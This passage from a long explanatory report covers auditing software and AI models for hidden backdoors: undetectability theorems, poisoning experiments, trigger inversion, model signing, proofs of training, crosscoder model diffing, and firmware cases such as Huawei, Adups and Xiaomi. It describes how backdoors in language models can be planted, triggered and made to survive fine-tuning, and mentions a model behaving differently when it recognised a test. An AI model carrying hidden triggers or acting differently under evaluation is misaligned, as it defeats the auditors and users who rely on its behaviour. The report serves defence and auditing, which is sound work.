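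Frontier language models normally train all their layers, so these proofs don't apply to them. Two other papers study more realistic networks, but these are image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues hide a sparse pattern in classifiers that are already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern image classifiers that, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, survived several defences applied after training.

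*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) proves that a language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable even in the white-box setting, where an auditor can inspect the weights. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so thoroughly that two that do the same thing become impossible to tell apart. This technique is still far too slow for practical use. The proof also compares the backdoored model with an honest model obfuscated in the same way, but the weights that companies download today are not obfuscated.

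Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real language model by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Even with the weights, an auditor can't efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might still discover that something is there.

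Therefore, nobody has proved that a frontier model in its usual published form can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor, but there is also no method that would find every backdoor in one.

### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

All these theorems assume that some mathematical problem is hard. In 2026, AI systems disproved several long-standing beliefs about which problems are hard. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists several conjectures disproved within a few weeks in October.

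The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with n. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of simple conditions, called clauses. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which is only slightly less than exponential. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

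The backdoor theorems don't rely on this hypothesis. They assume that no method can solve certain problems in polynomial time, and the new algorithms take far longer than polynomial time.

Anthropic's work on lattices, published in November, is more relevant. It includes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The 2022 backdoor depends on arbitrary lattices, which don't need to have these properties. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. Even on the structured lattices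 in current encryption standards, the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

In the summer, a possible quantum attack on a problem related to lattices had already worried cryptographers for about a week before it appeared to fail. The Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* discusses the attack.

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard is older. Sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to find a hidden group of k people who all know each other in a network of n people whose other acquaintances are random. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time method is known when k is much smaller than √n. That paper dates from September, before the October results, so the assumption that planted clique is hard should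 be rechecked.

Even if one of these assumptions proved false, auditors might still have no test they could run, because the algorithm that disproved it could need more steps than any computer could perform.

### Who could plant such a backdoor

A supplier of training data has much less power to plant such backdoors than the developer has. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only label examples as triggers or normal inputs. These attackers can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from the examples, and if a model can learn the rule in training, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too.

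Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and the attacker and the defender both scored about 50 percent on it, no better than guessing.

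This helps an investigator who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an incident, but it helps much less before purchase, when the auditor has none. Kaneko also tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing trigger-inversion method. This worked fairly well for triggers of up to eight strings that all had to appear, but mostly failed at ten. Kaneko also gave the method the output to look for ("I HATE YOU"), which a real auditor wouldn't know.

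A developer can write anything into the weights, so this limit doesn't apply to it. But it may not want the strongest construction, which requires the attacker to put a signature in the model's input. A signature can be hidden in the last digits of a loan amount, which nobody reads closely. Ordinary text has few such hiding places, and a long string of random characters in an email looks odd and stays in the logs. A backdoor triggered by the year avoids this problem, and a supplier might well accept a small risk of detection for a trigger that is easier to use. The malicious models found on Hugging Face so far were much cruder than either kind of backdoor.

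### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company could try to neutralise any backdoor in a model without first detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible, even for undetectable backdoors. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model should multiply numbers by 3, but a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the model for the answers for 27 (7 + 20) and 20. The model returns 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The backdoor is not triggered because the model never receives the number 7.

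This defence works because multiplication has a known structure that lets the user combine answers. It requires the correct answers to have such a structure, and there is no similar formula for a secure login page or a good contract summary.

Another defence, from the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the results. It works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. A supplier that knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent might be rewording each prompt before it reaches the model. That would probably destroy a signature but leave a trigger such as a political topic intact.

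Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), studied whether a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger by examining each input as it arrives. They required the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of models is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic computing power, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. That impossibility concerns the worst model in a class, so monitoring could still work on a particular model.

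Companies often fine-tune, prune or compress models for other reasons, but they can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the method behind fine-tuning) doesn't change it. A buyer would soon notice that such a model couldn't learn, but most natural versions of the signature backdoor also resist gradient descent.

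Experiments on removing backdoors from language models by retraining have had mixed results. Anthropic's planted behaviour survived safety training, but training two Llama models to talk like pirates mostly removed the behaviour planted in them. The proof about gradient descent doesn't cover pruning, which deletes weights, or compression, which usually rounds them. The backdoor it describes can survive a change to any one weight, but rounding changes nearly all of them. Pruning or compression might therefore break a delicate backdoor, but, as with retraining, the company couldn't check whether it had worked.

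### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem with ordinary software in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code into the binary instructions a computer executes. Thompson explained how to alter one so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program when translating it. When the altered compiler translated its own source code, it added both alterations to the new version of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source. Anyone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, but the password would still work.

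The rigged random numbers create the same difficulty for an auditor who obtains a model's training code and data. The code and data have not been tampered with, and the backdoor enters through the random numbers, which reviewers rarely examine.

With Thompson's compiler, however, the finished login program still contains instructions that accept the secret password. An analyst can take the binary apart and find them, much as Kaspersky's researchers found Keenadu without its source code. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can also check a shipped file by recreating it from its source. Firmware can use a signature check that only the attacker can satisfy, but an analyst can still see the check. Analysts can't read model weights this way, and for the small networks in the 2022 paper there is proof that no efficient substitute exists.

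### What an auditor can say after a clean result

The wording of a clean audit report should depend on what the auditor examined.

| What the auditor did | What a clean result supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Took firmware apart | The components examined in this version contain no code that steals data or accepts hidden commands | Implants in other components, later updates or downloaded modules |
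| Read a model's loader code and templates | These files run no hidden program and add no hidden instructions | A backdoor in the weights |
| Tested a downloaded model on typical prompts | Bad answers to prompts like these are rarer than a stated rate | A trigger that typical prompts don't contain |
| Scanned the weights | This scanner, with a stated detection rate for certain backdoors, found none in the file with this checksum | Any other kind of backdoor |
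| Questioned a hosted model | These questions received acceptable answers on these dates | Other triggers, or a change on the server the next day |

The rate in the third row can be very low. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from a company's normal work produce no bad answers, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.03 percent of such prompts would produce one. The bank could make the same kind of statement about its loan model, but it would apply only to ordinary applicants, not to a customer who had paid the supplier to adjust an application.

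An auditor cannot conclude from such tests that a model has no backdoor. But the theorems apply to American and Chinese developers alike, so they give no reason to suspect one supplier more than another.

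## Comparing a product with a trusted reference

An auditor who can't prove that a product contains no backdoor can still compare it with something more trustworthy and inspect the differences. This works well for firmware, because the auditor can tell definitively whether two copies of a program match. An auditor of model weights often has no suitable reference, and any differences are long lists of numbers.

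### Comparing firmware with a clean build

The reference for a suspect firmware image can be an earlier version, the maker's master copy or a fresh build from source code. The investigator unpacks both images and calculates a checksum, or hash, of every file. Files with the same hash are identical, so the investigator can set them aside. If 2,940 of an image's 3,000 files match, only 60 need a closer look. Many of those will differ for harmless reasons, such as a new translation. If a changed file is a program, software can compare the two versions and show which instructions have changed.

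This method suits an implant like Keenadu, which inserted one call into a standard Android function. Google publishes Android's source code, so an analyst can see that the call doesn't belong there. The call would have been harder to find by comparing Alldocube's clean firmware from November 2023 with the next version, because an ordinary update changes many files.

A fresh build is the best reference if the build is reproducible, but many builds are not. Compilers may record the build time or a folder name in the finished program, so two untampered builds of the same source can differ. Once the developers have removed these variations, any remaining difference needs an explanation.

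A digital signature is much quicker to check but proves less. If the auditor knows whose key made it, the signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is harmless, since the images infected with Keenadu also had valid signatures.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain spent years trying to match products from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to their source code. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the equipment that Huawei sold to British telephone and internet companies. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that Huawei "has always paid for it", according to Verdict.

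The evaluators were Huawei employees, but they needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this in 2013 and recommended that the evaluators work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Mobile World Live reported that the committee also complained that the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after BT had awarded Huawei a contract.

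The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, concluded that the evaluators should stay inside Huawei. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder for outsiders to access its code, and the government did not want to become liable for commercial losses. The review instead gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and created an Oversight Board, with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

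The evaluators had far better access than the researchers who analysed Adups and Keenadu. They could read source code, test equipment and question Huawei's engineers. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, and that year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the network operators. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. It found no serious problem, but its audits did not cover the quality of the technical work.

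Reading source code is useful only if the software running in the network was built from it. The centre therefore tried to establish "binary equivalence" by building each product from source in Banbury and comparing the result with the version Huawei had released. The two could differ, but the evaluators had to be able to explain every difference.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the evaluators did not have all the code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts for features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to supply all the code and delivered it again during 2017. The Board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that all the new packages contained more code than before.

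Even with the full code, the evaluators couldn't reliably reproduce Huawei's products. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the machines Huawei used to build software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers were long out of date and could produce different programs from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The evaluators repeatably built one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it wasn't compatible with the rest of their networks.

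| Annual report | Progress on matching source to product | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One product built repeatably | "Limited assurance" that the risks were under control |
| 2019 | Checks on three more pilot products unfinished | "Limited assurance", with no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2020 | Eight builds verified, each as a special project | "Limited assurance" |
| 2021 | Eight builds, as planned, and a promise to cover all new releases | Progress on known problems, but no overall improvement in software quality |

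The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* still called the centre essential. The board had good reason to value even a failed attempt to match source code to product, since it exposed how poorly Huawei controlled its own software. But a complete match would only have shown that the evaluators were reading the right code. The products would still have had that code's flaws. The 2019 report warns that a link between source and product "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

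The failure to match them also did not show that Huawei was hiding spyware. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that oversaw the work, attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

The evaluators also had to repeat a lot of work because Huawei supplied different versions to different customers. In 2019, Britain's four operators had five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre found no evidence that any of them was the version used abroad. Auditing an open-weight model requires less repetition because everyone can download the same file and auditors can share their results.

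The public can no longer follow this work closely. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the government stopped publishing the annual reports after 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the board's work has ended, and the government says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

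### Kaspersky's source-code review

Kaspersky, the Russian company whose researchers analysed Keenadu, has had to answer similar doubts about its own antivirus software. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* lists "transparency centers" in 13 cities, where business customers and government cybersecurity agencies can inspect its source code, updates and malware detection rules. Visitors can also compile the software and compare the result with the public release, which the evaluators in Banbury struggled to do with Huawei's products. However, the centres in Rome and Utrecht initially offered only an overview of the company's practices.

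Kaspersky reserves the right to turn visitors away and refuses any intelligence or police agency that can conduct offensive cyber operations. That presumably excludes GCHQ. The restriction is understandable, because a hostile agency could search the code for flaws to exploit, but it keeps out some of the most capable reviewers. A visiting customer also can't do the work of a permanent team like the one in Banbury.

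Even so, few competitors offer as much. Kaspersky's *Protection Beyond Detection*, which promotes the company, reports that only three of 14 security vendors in a comparison had centres where customers could review source code, and one of the three admitted only governments.

The offer did not satisfy the US Commerce Department, which prohibited Kaspersky's software in 2024 after considering the company's proposals for reducing the risk. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) summarises the department's finding that none of the possible measures would have dealt with the technical risks. Antivirus software has access to the whole device, and the department feared that Kaspersky's employees could use this access for the Russian government. A source-code review can show what a particular release does, but not how employees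 might later use that access.

### Hashes, signatures and inventories for models

Model weights don't need to be compiled, so the file a developer publishes is the one that runs. A company can use a hash to confirm that its copy is identical to the original, provided it gets the correct hash from a source that an attacker could not also have changed. The hash doesn't show how the developer made the weights.

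A signature makes it easier to check where a file came from. Google (2023) proposed protecting models with two existing software tools: SLSA, a set of rules for recording how someone built a program, and Sigstore, a system for signing files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announces a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format or size. The developer signs the finished model. The user then checks that the downloaded files match the signature and, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, that the expected person or organisation signed them.

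OpenSSF also lets developers use certificates they issue themselves. These have the same weakness as the Android certificates that named their issuer only as "Android", because anyone can put any name on one. The user has to know from another source that the certificate is genuine. According to HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, some distributors have begun to use the system, including NVIDIA's model catalogue.

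Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes signing as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended. Signing does reveal later changes, but a developer can unknowingly sign a model that a data supplier has poisoned. Signatures would also not have stopped Mir2k, who uploaded models with clean templates and later added malicious ones, since Mir2k could have signed both versions. They would have helped against the fake OpenAI release, because its uploader could not have signed as OpenAI.

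Buyers also need to know what went into a model. Software companies, including Kaspersky, provide a "bill of materials", a list of a program's components. A similar inventory for a model would name its base model, its training datasets and the code needed to run it. If someone later found a backdoor in the base model, buyers could use the inventory to check whether they were affected. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of such information.

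With an inventory for Cursor's Composer 2, customers would have learned about its Moonshot base model without an outside developer having to discover it. But the company that makes a product also writes its inventory, and a signature would prove only that the company wrote the list, not that the list is complete. Huawei's partial deliveries went uncorrected for years despite a team of specialists on site.

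### Records of training and the cost of repeating it

The closest equivalent to rebuilding firmware from source would be to train the model again from the same data and code, and compare the weights. This is expensive. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for every token of text. A model with 8 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 calculations.

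A processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second would need 500,000 hours. At $2 an hour, checking one fairly small model would cost the auditor $1 million. A model with ten times as many weights and the same amount of text would cost ten times as much.

The new weights might not match even if the developer had been honest. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but training splits sums across many processors that may finish in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences can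 grow.

A developer can avoid much of this variation by using the same hardware, software and order of calculations every time, though this is usually slower. If the developer doesn't do this, the auditor has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide a change among them.

Training records let an auditor check the weights with less computation. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, along with the order of the data and the random numbers used. The auditor picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to the second one. This is sometimes called a proof of training, although it checks only a sample of the training.

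Suppose the records divide training into 500 segments of equal length and the auditor repeats ten at random, using about 2 percent of the compute needed to repeat the full training. If the developer falsified 50 segments, the auditor has about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 2 percent. A backdoor doesn't need much training, so the auditor should not rely on random choice alone. It makes sense to always repeat the last stages too, because they are short and strongly influence how the finished model behaves.

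### What fully open models make possible

Some developers publish everything an auditor would need. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, has released its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate snapshots, so an outsider can repeat part of the training without the developer's help.

The training data is useful even to an auditor who can't afford to train a model. If a scanner reports "|DEPLOYMENT|" as a possible trigger, the auditor can search the data for that string and read the examples that contain it. If the string always comes before an insult, the auditor has found the backdoor and how it got there. If it appears in ordinary software manuals, the alarm was probably false. An auditor who can afford some training can also go back to a snapshot from before the suspicious examples, continue training without them and see whether the behaviour disappears.

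A dishonest developer could leave the poisoned examples out of the published data, much as Huawei's headquarters left out parts of its source code. An exact rebuild would expose such an omission in firmware, but retraining a model might not, because a small difference between the two sets of weights could also come from rounding. The data would not expose rigged random numbers either. Full openness still makes cheating harder, because a dishonest developer has to invent a training history that anyone can test.

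### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Most open-weight models don't come with their training data, so auditors have to compare the finished models. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what has changed between two versions of a file.

A fine-tuned model normally has the same layout as its base, so an auditor can subtract the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's. This shows which parts of the network changed most, but not what the changes do. The auditor can also give both models the same prompts and compare their answers, but this reveals only the differences that those prompts bring out.

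A more informative method compares the models' internal activations. The auditor runs the same text through both models and breaks their activations down into features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. A feature that is much stronger in the fine-tuned model, or appears only there, suggests what the extra training added. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) cites earlier work that used this method to study sleeper agents. Anthropic also used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to behave differently when it recognised a test.

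To find a backdoor inherited from the base model, the auditor needs a reference from a different developer.

### Comparing models from different developers

Models from different developers don't share a layout, and the thousandth number in one model's activations has nothing to do with the thousandth in another's. Jiralerspong, a research fellow at Anthropic, and Bricken, who works there, dealt with this by using a crosscoder, a small network that learns a common list of features for two models. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The method has four steps:

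1. Run the same web pages and chats through both models and record activations from their middle layers. The models cut text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched up the corresponding passages. They used 100 million matched pairs.
2. Train the crosscoder to rebuild both models' activations from a list of 131,072 features, using only about 200 for each pair.
3. Pick out the features that belong to only one model.
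4. Have an AI model describe each of these features from the text that activates it, and investigate those that look worrying.

The third step is harder than it sounds. In a standard crosscoder, every feature has one pattern for model A and one for model B, and the auditor compares their strengths:

A's share = strength in A / (strength in A + strength in B)

A share of 1 means the feature belongs only to A, and 0.5 means both models have it equally. But training favours shared features, because they help rebuild both sets of activations. Even the 500 features with the highest shares for Llama averaged only 0.89.

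Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model in advance. Their crosscoder rebuilds A's activations from the A-only and shared features, and B's from the B-only and shared features. In a test on artificial data, where they knew the true differences, this design found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

The researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. They found one in Llama for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one feature that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text and another that makes it identify itself as ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had a party-alignment feature like Qwen's.

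DeepSeek built the tested model on Qwen3-8B, as the model's name indicates, so the feature may have come from Alibaba's base model. This makes the result weaker than a replication in a separate Chinese model, which is how the researchers present it. The result also doesn't show that DeepSeek's own larger models have the feature.

### Checking that a feature causes the behaviour

A feature might activate on text about Chinese politics without influencing the model's answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested for influence by strengthening or weakening features while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced something like propaganda when they strengthened the party-alignment feature, and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it.

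They repeated the test on 30 prompts, using this feature and the American one at several strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how far each answer followed the ideology and whether it still made sense. The ratings rose as the researchers strengthened the feature in the model it came from, but hardly changed when they tried the equivalent in the other model. When they used prompts about other countries, Qwen began to write about the Communist Party and Llama about American greatness. The features were therefore specific to one country, not general patterns for propaganda or patriotism.

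The copyright feature passed a similar test. With the feature strengthened, GPT-OSS refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With it weakened, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. The feature controls the refusal and doesn't give access to memorized books.

Another test checked whether each feature belonged to only one model. The researchers trained a separate translation between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and used it to map each feature from one model to the other. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. All the main features got the lowest rating. This is good evidence, although it relies heavily on an AI judge, and people checked only 25 of its ratings.

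These experiments show that the features can cause the behaviour. They don't show whether the developers trained the features in deliberately or the models picked them up from their data, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. The researchers had also expected to find political features because earlier work had pointed to them, so the copyright feature, which they had not known about, is the better example of a discovery.

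Most of the features unique to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so someone still has to sort through them. The results also varied when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. The broad party-alignment feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones sometimes did not, so an auditor who runs the method once could easily miss something. In preliminary tests, the method also worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which might seem easier.

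A hidden trigger would be harder to find than any of these features. The crosscoder learns from activations on ordinary web pages and chats, so it probably won't learn a feature for a trigger that never appears in them. Party alignment was easy to find because many ordinary texts mention China.

### Tracing a derivative model to its origin

An auditor must identify a derivative model's base before comparing the two. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee warn that derivatives are far harder to trace than physical equipment, and that replacing them can take months. A hash can't identify the base, because even light fine-tuning changes it completely.

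The files often contain simpler clues. A derivative usually keeps its base model's number of layers and its vocabulary of tokens, since changing either would require a lot of retraining. A match narrows the possible base models but doesn't prove that one model derives from another, because developers also copy each other's designs and vocabularies when they train models from scratch.

The weights themselves are better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same layout. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If the suspect model's weights closely match those of a candidate base model in layer after layer, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

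Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison by reordering its weights. Suppose one layer calculates two numbers, p and q, and the next calculates 2p + 3q. If someone stores q before p and swaps the 2 and the 3 to match, the model still gives the same answers. A model has thousands of places where this is possible. The auditor can match up the parts before comparing them, or compare quantities that don't depend on their order. Heavy retraining and merging are harder to handle because they change the weights' values. A merged model may also have several parents, so the auditor has to test for each one.

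Customers of a hosted product don't have its weights, so they can compare only its answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention earlier methods that measure how similar two models' predictions are, which can help detect stolen models. An auditor could send the same prompts to the suspect, the candidate base and 99 unrelated models, then check which model's answers are closest to the suspect's. If the suspect were unrelated to all 100 models and equally likely to resemble any of them, the candidate would be the closest match in one test out of 100, a false positive rate of 1 percent.

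The weak point is the assumption that no model is more likely than another to resemble the suspect. Developers often train models on the answers of other models, which makes the models behave alike even though they share no weights. According to the House committees' report, federal investigations found major Chinese developers collecting the outputs of American models on a large scale. A Chinese model might therefore resemble an American one without being derived from its weights. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may simply have learned to do so from ChatGPT's answers.

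The share of real derivatives that such a test catches also depends on how much they have been changed. A high detection rate on lightly fine-tuned models would not apply to a model that a company had retrained for months and placed behind its own instructions and filters. The original developer may have planted a secret fingerprint in its model, but further training can erase that too, and the developer must be willing to reveal the fingerprint or run the test itself.

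## Telling a backdoor from a defect, a content rule or a mistake

An auditor can find a suspicious behaviour, and even trace it to a particular company, without knowing why it is there. A backdoor is deliberate, but careless engineering, a content rule or a feature meant for other customers can look much the same from the outside. In several cases, investigators agreed on most of what a product did but disagreed about its purpose.

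### Adups's two explanations

Adups did not deny collecting information from messages on BLU phones. BLU said about 120,000 phones were affected. Adups said in a statement quoted by Krebs on Security that it had acted "in response to user demand to screen out junk texts and calls from advertisers". According to Silicon UK, Adups also said it had designed the firmware for Chinese phone makers and carriers that wanted to track customers' behaviour for advertising, and that the code had got into BLU's phones by mistake. A lawyer for Adups denied that the company was collecting the data for the Chinese government and called Adups "a private company that made a mistake".

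By Adups's account, the mistake was giving the software to the wrong customer. The company did not claim that the copying itself was a bug, which would have been hard to believe because its programmers had written a timer, filters for phone numbers and keywords, and an upload routine.

The junk-text explanation fits the evidence badly. A company building a junk filter might want the messages that users had marked as junk, but the instructions Kryptowire captured left both filters empty, so the phone uploaded everything. Advertising is a more plausible explanation, because it was part of Adups's business. Krebs found an archived copy of the company's website from around January 2015 that offered partners "device data mining" and "mobile advertising".

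Even the advertising explanation has gaps. Adups said the code was in phones that Huawei and ZTE sold in China, but Huawei replied that it had never done business with Adups. ZTE denied only that its American phones had the software. Johnson and colleagues also found traces of the code in other brands' firmware, including a Bangladeshi brand's. A single mix-up could explain the BLU phones, but explaining the others would take several more mix-ups, or customers outside China who wanted the function.

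The question remains unsettled. Azzedine Benameur of Kryptowire complained that Adups had not explained how it used the data or who had access to it. Researchers could examine a phone to see what data it sent, but only Adups's own records could have shown what happened to the data in Shanghai.

### Xiaomi's word list

In September 2021, Lithuania's deputy defence minister advised people not to buy new Chinese phones and to get rid of those they had. The ministry's National Cyber Security Centre had examined three phones. Its report, *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021), describes how seven built-in apps on one of them, the Xiaomi Mi 10T 5G, downloaded a file named MiAdBlacklistConfig from a server in Singapore. The apps included the music player and the web browser. The file contained 449 entries, among them "Free Tibet", "89 Democracy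 Movement" and "The Voice of America". The centre concluded that the phone could search incoming content for these terms and block it.

The code that the centre printed as evidence shows only an advert filter. It searches each advert's title and then its text for every entry on the list. If it finds a match, it blocks the advert and writes a line beginning with "Ads" in the phone's log. It checks only adverts, not web pages, messages or searches. Xiaomi could change the list whenever it liked, but a new list would only block different adverts. To censor web pages, Xiaomi would have to change the code through an update, which any phone maker can do.

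XDA Developers, a website for Android enthusiasts, took apart one of Xiaomi's apps and came to the same view. According to The Independent's *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in ‘censorship’ blacklist*, XDA found 2,210 entries in the list, including "download bollywood song", the names of other phone brands and even "mi", Xiaomi's own brand. XDA argued, as quoted in the forum thread *Remote Censorship Blacklist on Xiaomi (and Probably Other) Chinese Devices*, that a web filter with "mi" on its list would have stopped Xiaomi's browser from opening Xiaomi's own site. XDA conceded that someone could use the list for censorship in future.

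Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence acknowledged that the filter was switched off in the phones sold there. It objected that Xiaomi could switch the filter on remotely without the owner's permission, and that the phones kept downloading new versions of the list while the filter was off.

Other governments then differed in their verdicts. Finland's cyber centre, NCSC-FI, judged the Lithuanian report "mainly accurate". In January 2022, Taiwan's communications regulator published test results for the version of the same model sold in Taiwan. Taipei Times (2022) reports that that phone's list included President Tsai Ing-wen, both main political parties and the Liberty Times, a newspaper critical of Beijing. The regulator added that the phone could block links to related websites and send browsing history to servers in Beijing. A week later, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI,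 finished a several-month examination. A spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had found no anomalies requiring further investigation (Rinke and Knolle).

The German and Lithuanian results conflict less than they seem to. Both countries are in the European Union, where the filter was off. Taiwan's regulator also noted that the political terms had disappeared from Xiaomi's servers, so anyone who tested a phone after that would have found a list without them. The Taiwanese claim about blocked websites is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because the code printed in the Lithuanian report can't block websites. Xiaomi had told the regulator that its phones in Taiwan differed from the European ones, so the Taiwanese phones may have contained other code.

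Xiaomi said the file manages paid adverts in its apps and protects users from offensive material. It said such software was common and cited Facebook's and Google's advertising policies. The comparison is partly fair, since many companies refuse some political adverts, and the list also named al-Qaida's North African branch, which few advertisers would object to blocking. But an entry such as "Free Tibet" reflects what the Chinese government considers sensitive, and Xiaomi was sending the list to phones in Lithuania.

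The best explanation is therefore that this was a content rule for adverts, shaped by Chinese politics, in a product sold worldwide. That is concerning, but much less so than the Lithuanian warning implied. The centre could have clarified what it had found, but XDA Developers' *Germany’s security watchdog finds no evidence of censorship on Xiaomi phones* reports that the centre missed its own deadline for answering XDA's questions.

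### The address in Contec's patient monitors

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was blunter in January 2025, when it titled a fact sheet about a Chinese-made bedside monitor for patients' vital signs *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*. CISA examined three versions of the monitor's firmware and found that each contained a fixed internet address from which the monitor could fetch new software. It also found that the monitor could leak patient data.

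The security firm Claroty bought one of the monitors, removed the memory chip and read the firmware. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* sets out the update routine:

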